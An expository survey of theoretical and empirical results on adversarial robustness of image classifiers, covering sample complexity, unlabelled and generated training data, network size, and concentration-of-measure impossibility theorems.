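Prach and Lampert looked for similar behaviour in real images. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output scores, taken together as a vector, never move farther than the input does. If the correct label's score leads all others by more than √2 × r, no attack within Euclidean distance r can change the answer, so certified robust accuracy can be computed without searching for attacks. They used r = 36/255, or about 0.14.

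They trained such networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less. The networks could fit the training set robustly with almost no error, so a lack of capacity was not the obstacle.

The amount of data clearly matters, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not rise as the theorem would suggest. In the hypercube with D = 23, going from 50,000 to 100,000 examples raises the best possible average robust accuracy only from 50.6% to 51.2%, and accuracy stays near 50% until the sample is comparable to the number of corners. On CIFAR-10, the gains were steady over a wide range of sample sizes. The networks evidently found robust patterns that carry over from one picture to another, which the hypercube lacks.

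A second set of experiments looked for a counterpart to the last coordinate. Principal component analysis replaces the 3,072 pixel values with 3,072 new coordinates, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The components after the first 512 hold only about 2% of the variance. A standard network given only these components still classified about 85% of test pictures correctly.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training | Certified accuracy, test |
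|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

The pictures in the bottom row lack the intermediate components, 17 to 512, which lowers standard accuracy by 8 points and certified accuracy by 27. Adding the 2,560 weak components to the first 16 doubles standard accuracy but raises certified accuracy by only 4 points. The weak components act much like the last coordinate of the hypercube, and the first 16 resemble the corner, which a network can memorize without learning much about new pictures.

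Prach and Lampert attribute this to the small size of the weak components. A rough calculation supports this explanation for the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance but still allow 39% standard accuracy. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two pictures typically differ by about 0.28 along these components, and an attacker with r = 0.14 can move both to the midpoint. But across all 2,560 weak components, a picture typically lies about 2 from the average picture, or 14 times r, so size alone does not prevent a robust classifier from using them. The experiment shows only that 1-Lipschitz networks made little use of them.

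### When the attack also changes the right answer

Gourdeau and colleagues proved a broader result under the exact-in-the-ball definition, where the correct answer is the true function's value at the altered input. The inputs are strings of D bits, and the attacker may flip a single bit. They call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions and these differ on every input. They showed that no nontrivial class is robustly learnable for all distributions with a number of examples polynomial in D.

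Their introductory example uses dictators, functions that copy one bit of the input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and suppose the two bits are always equal in the data.

| First two bits | c₁ | c₂ | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | only after an attack |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | only after an attack |

A learner cannot tell from any amount of data which of the two candidates, c₁ or c₂, is the true function. This doesn't affect standard error, because both candidates have zero standard error whichever one is true. But the attacker can turn any input into one on which c₁ and c₂ disagree, where any classifier's prediction is wrong for one of them. The classifier's robust errors against c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least 100%. If a coin flip picks the true function, the expected robust error of any learner is at least 50%.

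The general proof constructs the same situation for any non-trivial class. Such a class contains two functions that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second by flipping one bit at a time, some flip must turn agreement into disagreement. Let z be the input just before that flip. The proof then uses a distribution that almost always produces z, or at least a string that matches z on all the bits that matter.

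Suppose, for example, that there are 100 bits, all of which matter, and that each differs from z with probability one in a billion. A million training examples are then all identical to z with probability of about 90%. In that case the learner cannot tell the two functions apart, yet nearly every test input is one bit flip away from a point where they differ. Unlike in the dictator example, more data would eventually help, but for some distributions the required amount is larger than any polynomial in D.

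Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls this distribution "badly-behaved, and quite unnatural". Under the uniform distribution, however, stronger attackers cause the same difficulty. Suppose two conjunctions on 100-bit strings each give the label 1 only when all 40 bits on a list are 1, the two lists share no bits, and an attacker can flip 20 bits. A list is so rarely all ones that even a billion random examples will almost certainly all have the label 0 under both functions. But at least half of all strings have 20 or more ones on the second list. The attacker can change the remaining bits on that list to 1 without completing the first list, and the two functions then disagree. If a coin flip decides which function is the target, any learner therefore has an expected robust error of about 25% or more.

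In general, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions robustly grows at least exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. If the attacker can flip at most on the order of log D bits, a polynomial number of examples is enough under the uniform distribution and other distributions that give neighbouring strings similar probabilities.

A learner can overcome the distribution-free impossibility result if it has another source of information. Gourdeau considers an oracle that checks whether a proposed classifier agrees with the true function everywhere within a given distance of a training input, and otherwise returns a counterexample. If that distance equals the attacker's budget, robust learning becomes possible for every distribution, though the number of queries depends on the class. If the distance is smaller, distribution-free robust learning remains impossible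 for a wide variety of classes.

### Why the VC rates still hold

The rates of Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri compare robust and standard learning of the same class H. In Prach and Lampert's construction, the two tasks need different classes. A class containing only one classifier, the sign of the last coordinate, is enough for standard accuracy. A class that contains a robust classifier for every φ must label the corners in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 2^(D−1). For D = 23 this is 4,194,304, and 50,000 examples are far fewer than half of that. The textbook theorem already implies that no learner can learn this class from so few examples, with or without an attacker. The attacker makes the problem harder by removing the last coordinate, so that the learner needs the larger class.

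One could instead use a small class such as half-spaces, which has d = 24 here. The VC guarantee then holds with a modest number of examples, but it only promises accuracy close to that of the best half-space, which is poor. Once the attacker has set the last coordinate to zero, a half-space must predict φ from the corner alone. By Sauer's lemma, there are too few half-spaces for any of them to match a typical φ, and for all but a negligible share of the functions φ, even the best half-space has a robust accuracy below 51%. So robustness can require many more examples than standard accuracy, even though it requires no more for a fixed class, because the class that sufficed for standard accuracy may contain no robust classifier.

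Gourdeau and colleagues' theorem differs from the VC rates because it defines error differently. The VC rates use the constant-in-the-ball definition, under which a training example (x, y) also gives the correct label for every altered version of x. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof depends on this when it uses the fact that a classifier trained on an example is right at that example's witness. Gourdeau and colleagues use the exact-in-the-ball definition, under which the correct label at the witness may differ from y and may not be revealed by any training example.

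In the dictator example, the VC guarantee holds but is useless, because any classifier does as well as the best in the class. Like parity functions, dictators have a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%, since flipping one bit can always change the output.

A learner can still use the VC rates if it may assume that the true label is constant within the attacker's reach. This assumption excludes Gourdeau and colleagues' construction, in which two functions agree at z and disagree one flip away, so at least one of them changes its label between the two points. Whether the impossibility result matters in practice therefore depends on how often a permitted alteration changes the correct label. Small alterations to a photograph are unlikely to do so, but Gourdeau's thesis gives handwritten digits as a less clear case, since a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

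### Two different uses of the name

The theorems so far show that every learner fails on some problem for which a good classifier exists. Other results with the same name are about classifiers rather than learners. They describe a distribution on which every classifier is vulnerable, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses the name in this way. It starts from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which high standard accuracy rules out high robust accuracy, and its main theorem is that, for a rich set of distributions, no classifier can withstand even modest perturbations. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) applies the name to another statement, that a fixed model with high accuracy on one distribution has low accuracy on some other.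 This is true of any model, since reversing all the labels produces such a distribution.

This difference affects what might improve robustness. In the hypercube, more data or prior knowledge of φ solves the problem. If every classifier is vulnerable on a distribution, neither helps, and one has to accept a smaller radius or a different definition of error. Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that a good classifier for ordinary photographs exists. If they are right, no theorem under which every classifier is vulnerable to small changes can apply to such photographs. But a learner may still be unable to find that classifier from 50,000 labelled pictures.

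## Extra data needed under particular distributions

In the hypercube problem, robust learning needs a lot of data because the labels follow no pattern in the features the attacker cannot erase. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning also needs extra data under a much simpler distribution, where the best classifier is linear and nearly perfect even under attack.

### Two Gaussian classes

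In their first model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is y times a fixed vector μ, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of the D coordinates. The learner does not know μ, whose length is √D. For example, suppose D = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5.

If μ were known, a classifier could output the sign of μ₁x₁ + … + μ_Dx_D. Its robust error at r = 0.5 would be about 1.5 in 100 million, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict here, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The learner only has to estimate μ, and the natural estimate is v, the average of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label. Every coordinate of v equals the correct +1 or −1 plus noise of size σ/√n.

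The classifier based on v gives a fresh input the score v₁x₁ + … + v_Dx_D. On the correct side, this score averages about D, because the errors in the coordinates of v mostly cancel. Divided by the score's standard deviation, the average is

√D / (σ√(1 + σ²/n)).

For n = 1, this is about √D/σ², or 2.2, which gives a standard classification error of 1.5%. One example is enough for this accuracy, although 42% of the coordinates of v still have the wrong sign.

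The attacker lowers the score by r(|v₁| + … + |v_D|), and in a sum of absolute values the errors cannot cancel. While n is much smaller than σ², noise dominates each coordinate and |vᵢ| averages about 0.8σ/√n. The attacker then removes 0.8rDσ/√n from a score of about D, so the classifier survives only if

n > 0.64 r²σ².

One training example is enough for good standard accuracy as long as σ² is at most a constant times √D. At the largest σ² within this bound, robustness takes on the order of r²√D examples. With σ = 5 and r = 0.5, the classifier reaches 50% robust accuracy at about four examples.

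| Training examples n | Coordinates of v with the wrong sign | Standard error | Robust error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 1.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.002% | 62% |
| 16 | 21% | below 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The table describes one learner. To show that no other learner can do much better, Schmidt and colleagues draw μ at random from a Gaussian and estimate it from the training sample. The best estimate is m = v × n/(n + σ²), which is v shrunk towards zero. Given the training sample, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian centred on m, and new negative inputs follow an equally wide Gaussian centred on −m. If no coordinate of m exceeds r in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

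This attack works while n is below about r²σ²/(8 log D), which matches the upper bound except for constants and the logarithm. The attacker does not need to see the classifier, because the same two shifts defeat every learner trained on that sample. This is a simple model of why one altered image often fools several networks.

The constants matter at realistic sizes. For D = 3,072, σ = 5 and r = 0.5, the theorem rules out robust learning only from about 0.1 examples or fewer, so it rules out nothing. If σ² grows in proportion to √D, D must reach about a million before the theorem rules out robust learning from a single example.

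### Binary features

The second model has the same standard sample complexity but behaves differently under attack. Each input coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, or 60% of the time when τ = 0.1. At that τ, with D = 3,072 coordinates, a linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights has a standard error of about 1.2%.

Under an attack with r = 0.1, the same classifier is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. More data helps a linear learner only up to a point, because no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6 once r exceeds 3τ, which is 0.3 here. But a learner can first replace every input number with its sign. This nonlinear step undoes any change smaller than 1, so with one example the robust error is again 1.2% for every r below 1.

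Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. When they replaced the first layer of a network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. At r = 0.1, thresholding with ordinary training came close to the best robustness known at the time. On CIFAR-10, where intermediate pixel values are common, thresholding made no significant difference.

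Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, the networks needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, where standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These experiments do not test the √D formula, because they varied the number of examples but not the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues note that the lower bound may not apply to real images if their noise is smaller than in the model, or if the learner has prior information about the classes, for instance through the design of the network.

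### Why the worst-case rates still hold

The VC rates for half-spaces, which are the same with and without an attacker, describe the hardest distribution. For 3,072 pixels and an error of 1%, they give roughly 300,000 examples. In the Gaussian example, the averaging classifier needs 2 examples for a standard error of 1% and 16 for a robust error of 1%. Robust learning therefore needs more data than standard learning under this distribution, though both need far less than in the worst case.

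Robust linear classification can need far more data than standard classification in high dimensions, even when the classes are well separated. Gaussian classes overlap, but classes in many real tasks lie far apart. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) therefore studies distributions for which some linear classifier has zero robust error. Let ρ be the diameter of the data divided by the distance from the best separating boundary to the nearest input. With n training examples, the standard maximum-margin method has an expected standard error of order ρ²/n, regardless of the dimension D. But the paper proves that for every learner and every n, there is a distribution with bounded ρ on which the expected robust error is at least of order D/n.

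In the hard distributions, the two classes are just far enough apart for a classifier to withstand attacks of size r. Any boundary in the gap has perfect standard accuracy, but only one withstands every attack. To find it, the learner has to see examples close to the edges of both classes, and the number of examples it needs grows with D. This is the worst-case rate for half-spaces, so here an attacker raises the number of examples needed by a factor of D instead of √D without exceeding the VC bound.

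If the gap is wider than the attack requires, the factor disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed a simple form of adversarial training in which the learner goes through the examples one by one and finds the worst allowed alteration of each. If the current classifier gets it wrong, the learner adds the altered input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The expected robust error is of order ρ_r²/n, where ρ_r is the ratio ρ computed with every input replaced by its perturbation set. The formula does not contain D, but it becomes useless as the spare margin shrinks to zero. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on how much wider the gap is than the attack requires, not only on whether a robust classifier exists.

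### Unlabelled data

In the Gaussian model, the labels are not the expensive part. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a learner can pay the additional cost in unlabelled inputs, using an old method called self-training:

1. Average the few labelled examples to get a first classifier, which is accurate but not robust.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
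3. Average those inputs with their guessed labels to get the final classifier.

Wrong guesses have a limited effect. If a fraction e of the guessed labels is wrong, the new average is (1 − 2e)μ plus noise, which still points in nearly the right direction. If a third of the labels are wrong, the signal shrinks to μ/3, and using about nine times as many inputs makes up for the loss. With σ = 5 and a first classifier that errs 1.5% of the time, one labelled example and about 17 unlabelled ones are about as useful as 16 labelled ones.

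The learner needs more unlabelled data when some of it is irrelevant. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to either class, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

Carmon and colleagues then applied the method to CIFAR-10. They selected 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection CIFAR-10 came from, and labelled them with an ordinary network. They trained a second network on all the pictures with a robust loss. At r = 8/255, its accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, the best earlier method without extra data. Its standard accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra pictures improved robustness only when combined with robust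 training.

Other runs show how little the labels mattered. With only 8,000 labelled pictures and the 500,000 unlabelled ones, the method beat robust training on all 50,000 labels. On SVHN they could compare guessed labels with true ones for the same 531,000 additional pictures:

| SVHN training data | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, r = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
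| The same, plus 531,000 with guessed labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Three other groups worked on the idea independently in the same year. One of them proved a similar theorem for the Gaussian model, with on the order of r²√D unlabelled inputs, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). *Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses the model and restates both the gap and the result that unlabelled data can close it.

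### Synthetic data

Generated images have since replaced collected ones as the extra training data. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench use them. The images now usually come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) runs adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images, up to a thousand times the size of the original training set. Work on certified robustness also uses generated images, but fewer of them. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), each CIFAR-10 training batch contains three generated images, drawn from a pool of 4 million, for every real one.

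This success is harder to explain with the Gaussian model than the gain from unlabelled photographs is. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learner, including one that fits a generator to its n examples and then trains on the generator's output. That output cannot contain more information about μ than the n examples do. If a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 pictures improves robustness, those 50,000 pictures must have contained information about robust classification that earlier training methods did not extract. A likely reason is that diffusion models have useful built-in assumptions about images, which would be a form of the prior information that Schmidt and colleagues mentioned.

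### Networks too small to be robust

More data helps only if the network can represent a robust classifier. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that a ReLU network with about nD parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify n training examples from two well-separated classes, where D is the count of numbers in each input. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, nD is about 150 million. They also proved that robust accuracy on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in D, even if a linear classifier has perfect standard accuracy.

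The proof uses nearly the same hypercube construction that Prach and Lampert later used to bound the number of examples. Here each of the first D − 1 coordinates takes one of two values that are ½ apart. Once an attacker erases the last coordinate, a robust network must compute the arbitrary labelling φ from the others. If networks with p parameters could do this for every φ, they would shatter all 2^(D−1) points. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with p, so p must be exponential in D. A counting argument extends this to networks that fail on a small constant share of the points. For D = 3,072, the bound is about 10^154 parameters, ignoring constants.

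As in the hypercube, the difficulty comes from a φ without structure. Li and colleagues also consider more structured data, where the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface inside the D-dimensional space. A network whose size is exponential in k, up to a factor of log D in the exponent, is then enough, but in the worst case the size must still grow exponentially with k. For handwritten digits, they cite an estimate of k ≈ 10.

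They conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than weak training algorithms, explains the low robust accuracy on test data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proposes a related mechanism, in which training favours simple features that are easy to fit over complex robust ones. But the theorem only shows that some distributions require enormous networks. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues attribute their seven-point gain over TRADES to the unlabelled images, so network size cannot have been the only thing holding robust accuracy at 55%.

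## Impossibility results from concentration of measure

In most of the problems discussed so far, a robust classifier exists, and the difficulty is finding it from limited data or fitting it into a limited network. Several results from 2018 and 2019 apply to a classifier regardless of how it was found. Let E be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, and let E_r be the set of inputs within the attacker's radius r of E. For many high-dimensional distributions, E_r contains nearly every input at a fairly small r, even if E has a probability of only 1%.

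### How a small error set expands

Suppose the D coordinates of an input are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, build on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every set E:

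P(E_r) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + r/σ ).

The two sides are equal if E is a half-space. Under a normal distribution, half-spaces expand least of all sets. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares this with the older fact that, in the plane, a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area.

If P(E) is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(P(E)) is −2.33. At least half of all inputs are therefore within 2.33σ of E, and at least 99% are within 4.65σ.

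The dimension D does not appear in the inequality, but it matters because inputs are farther apart when D is larger, while the distance to E does not increase. Two random inputs are typically σ√(2D) apart, which is 78σ for D = 3,072, so 4.65σ is only 6% of that distance. In one dimension, 4.65σ would be several times the typical distance between inputs.

The concentration function describes the same effect in other spaces:

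α(r) = 1 − [ the smallest P(A_r) over all sets A with P(A) ≥ 1/2 ].

A space is concentrated if α(r) falls quickly as r grows. For the normal distribution, α(r) = 1 − Φ(r/σ), which falls to 2.3% at r = 2σ.

This function only covers sets with at least half of the probability, and error sets are usually much smaller. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extend the result to smaller sets in two steps. First, if P(E) is larger than α(b) for some distance b, then E expanded by b has more than half of the probability. Suppose instead that it had at most half. Then the inputs farther than b from E would have at least half, and expanding the set of those inputs by b would cover at least 1 − α(b) of the probability. The uncovered part would be too small to contain E, so some of those inputs would be within b of E, which is a contradiction.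 Second, since the expanded set has more than half of the probability, expanding it further by c covers at least 1 − α(c).

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to normal Lévy families, sequences of spaces in which α(r) is at most k₁ × exp(−k₂r²D) for constants k₁ and k₂. An attacker then needs moves of order 1/√D to turn a constant error rate into a robust error near 100%. Spheres and cubes belong to such families when distances are suitably scaled, and so does any distribution with independent coordinates if one measures distance by the share of coordinates that change. In that last case, an inequality by Talagrand gives concrete numbers. If the attacker can replace r coordinates, then

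P(E_r) ≥ 1 − exp(−r²/D) / P(E).

With D = 10,000 and an error of 1%, replacing 304 coordinates is enough to fool the classifier on 99% of inputs. The inequality requires independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which. They proved that the average distance from an input on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere is at most of order

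Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √D.

The error set that stays farthest from the other inputs is a cap around one pole. With D = 500 and an error of 1%, even this cap extends down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, and most of the sphere's surface is close to the equator. Better accuracy increases the distance slowly. To double the distance, a classifier would have to reduce its error from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

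Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million such points with D = 500. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But an attack that moved inputs only along their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random inputs on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random inputs were 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks with three architectures and various amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. This was true of an 8-layer network with 29 million parameters as well as a much simpler one. So the errors were about as far from typical inputs as they could be, and only a lower error rate could have made these networks much more robust.

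The theorem allows a perfect classifier to be robust, and Gilmer and colleagues found one. The simplest of the three networks separates the classes with an ellipsoid and makes no errors if each of 500 coefficients lies in a certain range. All 500 coefficients were in that range when the network received new data throughout training. When it had only a million examples, more than half fell outside it, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

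### Dohmatob's threshold

The "strong no free lunch" theorem by Dohmatob covers a wider range of distributions. Let P be the distribution of the inputs in one class. The theorem assumes that every other distribution Q satisfies

W(Q, P) ≤ σ × √(2 × KL(Q, P)).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q is P restricted to a set of probability q, the divergence is log(1/q), with the natural logarithm.

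Let err be the classifier's error on this class and a its robust accuracy. Restrict P to the error set to get Q₁, and to the inputs that withstand the attack to get Q₂. Every input that withstands the attack is more than r away from the error set, so W(Q₁, Q₂) is at least r. A detour through P cannot be shorter than the direct route, so

r ≤ W(Q₁, P) + W(P, Q₂) ≤ σ√(2 log(1/err)) + σ√(2 log(1/a)).

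The first term on the right is the threshold r₀ = σ√(2 log(1/err)). For any r above r₀, solving for a gives

a ≤ exp( −(r − r₀)² / (2σ²) ).

For an error of 1%, r₀ is 3.03σ. If an attacker can move inputs 2σ farther than r₀, robust accuracy is at most e⁻², or 13.5%. If the inputs are normally distributed, the isoperimetric inequality gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy.

| Allowed move r | Robust error, Dohmatob's bound | Robust error, normal distribution |
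|---|---|---|
| σ | no guarantee beyond 1% | at least 9% |
| 3.03σ | no guarantee beyond 1% | at least 76% |
| 4σ | at least 37% | at least 95% |
| 5.03σ | at least 86.5% | at least 99.7% |
| 6.07σ | at least 99% | at least 99.99% |

Dohmatob's bound holds for many distributions that are not normal. For a sphere of radius R, σ can be set to about R/√D, which gives a result like that of Gilmer and colleagues. The bound also holds for a normal distribution that is wider in some directions than in others, but σ is then the largest standard deviation, so the threshold can be very large if the inputs vary a lot in even a few directions.

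The threshold depends only weakly on the error, rising from 3.03σ to 5.26σ as the error falls from 1% to one in a million. Still, a concentrated distribution can have a robust classifier if the classes are far enough apart. In the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues with σ = 5, the best classifier errs on fewer than one in 10^28 inputs, so its threshold is above 11σ. The attack in that example changes each of the 3,072 coordinates by 0.5, a Euclidean distance of 5.5σ, and the best classifier almost always withstands it.

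### When the attacker has a limit per coordinate

A move of 3.03σ spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by about 0.055σ. Dohmatob derives a corollary that an attacker who may change every coordinate by this amount reaches the same threshold. The corollary is not true in general, because a Euclidean attacker can change a single coordinate by the whole 3.03σ, which a limit of 0.055σ per coordinate rules out.

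Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and a classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33σ, which is 1% of the time. Changing every coordinate by 0.055σ raises its error only to 1.2%. At 0.11σ, the robust error should be at least 99% according to the corollary, but it is actually 1.3%. Prescott and colleagues proved that for independent normal coordinates with equal variance, no error set of the same probability has a lower robust error than this kind when the attacker has a limit per coordinate. The robust error is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + r/σ), where r is now the limit per coordinate, so high dimension no longer helps the attacker.

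The 0.055σ figure is right for classifiers that use all coordinates about equally, like the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues. If the error set is a half-space with equal weights on all 3,072 coordinates, changing each by 0.055σ raises the error from 1% to 76%. Dohmatob trained a network on simulated data of that type, and its accuracy collapsed when the perturbation exceeded the predicted value. This is evidence about only one of the classifiers that the corollary covers, since it applies to all of them.

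### Theorems that include perfect classifiers

The results so far need a non-empty error set. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid this by expanding the regions to which the classifier assigns different labels. They assume that a generator turns a list of independent standard normal numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The generator has Lipschitz constant L, so a latent move of length t changes the image by at most Lt. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then the share of images whose predicted label an attacker can change with a Euclidean move of r is at least

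1 − √(π/2) × exp( −r² / (2L²) ).

For r = 2L, this is 83%. A sharper version gives 95% for two equally frequent labels and 99.5% for ten, so more labels make the attacker's task easier. If L = 1 and images have the same typical length as latent vectors of 10,000 numbers, that length is about 100, and a change of 2 is 2% of it.

These altered images are outputs of the generator, so a defence that rejects unnatural inputs would not catch them. The limits hardly change if the attacker may also leave the generator's range. Any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce before classifying it. If an attacker moves a generated image by less than half the distance needed to change its label within the range, the nearest generated image is still too close to the starting image to have a different label. The modified classifier is therefore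 at least half as robust against arbitrary changes as the original classifier is against changes within the range.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to people too, since people also assign labels to images. If people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make no assumption about a generator. Their inputs lie in the cube of all points with coordinates between 0 and 1, and the density of each class is at most U, where a uniform distribution over the whole cube has density 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube, where the classifier gives other labels, then has at least half of the volume, and its expansion covers nearly everything. A random input from the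 class is misclassified, or an attacker can change its label with a Euclidean move of r, with probability at least

1 − U × exp(−πr²) / (2πr).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the published theorem.

Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so that U = 2 and a perfect classifier exists. A move of length r = 1 is then enough to change the label of at least 98.6% of inputs. For comparison, two random points of the cube are about 23 apart in 3,072 dimensions.

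The bound on the density is a stronger assumption than it may seem. If a class uniformly fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.99, that cube has volume 0.99^3072, so the density of the class is about 26 trillion. The theorem then gives no guarantee for r below about 3. With sides of 0.5, it gives none below r = 26, which is more than the typical distance between two points in the unit cube.

A large D does not by itself make inputs vulnerable either. Suppose we enlarge every picture by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels. D quadruples, and the Euclidean distances between pictures double. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the move needed to defeat every possible classifier also doubles, so the larger pictures are no more vulnerable relative to their size. In the theorem, U grows just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

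On the cube, too, the result changes when the attacker has a limit per pixel. If a classifier labels inputs by whether the first pixel is above 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most r = 8/255 can change the labels only of inputs whose first pixel is within 8/255 of 0.5, or about 6% of a uniform distribution. Shafahi and colleagues note that their bound for this type of attack is weak but nearly tight.

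### How the definition of an error changes the result

Whether these theorems apply to a perfect classifier depends on how one defines robust error. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed, the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the attacker can move inputs by 2σ. One classifier uses the true boundary at 0, and another uses a boundary at 0.025σ, so it misclassifies 1% of unperturbed inputs.

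| Classifier's boundary | Standard error | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 0% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0% |
| 0.025σ | 1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Under the first two definitions, both classifiers fail almost completely, because most inputs lie within 2σ of the true boundary. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, a standard error of 1% raises the robust error from zero to 95.6%. The robust error would be 37% if the misclassified 1% were instead in the far tail, beyond 2.33σ.

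| Result | Assumption about the inputs | Definition of robust error | Applies to perfect classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | Exact in the ball | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated space, such as a normal Lévy family | Exact in the ball | No |
| Dohmatob | Transport inequality within each class | Constant in the ball | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with normal latent vectors | Prediction change | Yes |
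| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on the cube or sphere | Constant in the ball | Yes |

For a perfect classifier, the theorems of Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. describe the task itself. A robust classifier for two evenly spread classes would require most inputs of one class to be far from the other class, which is impossible in a concentrated space. Under these assumptions, a successful attack on a perfect classifier may produce an input that truly belongs to the other class. A theorem about a perfect classifier cannot explain why a model mislabels an altered photograph that still shows a frog, unless people are wrong to call it a frog.

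### Comparison with VC theory

A VC bound describes a learner that chooses a classifier from a class H after seeing n examples. The concentration theorems depend only on the distribution, the attacker and the size of the error set, so they apply equally to a classifier trained on a billion pictures and to one written by hand.

Where the impossibility result does not apply to a perfect classifier, more data improves robustness by shrinking the error set, but only slightly. In the realizable case, standard error falls roughly like d/n. If we ignore constants, going from n = 100d to n = 10,000d lowers the error from 1% to 0.01% and raises Dohmatob's threshold from 3.03σ to 4.29σ. Doubling the 3.03σ threshold to 6.07σ would take n = 100,000,000d.

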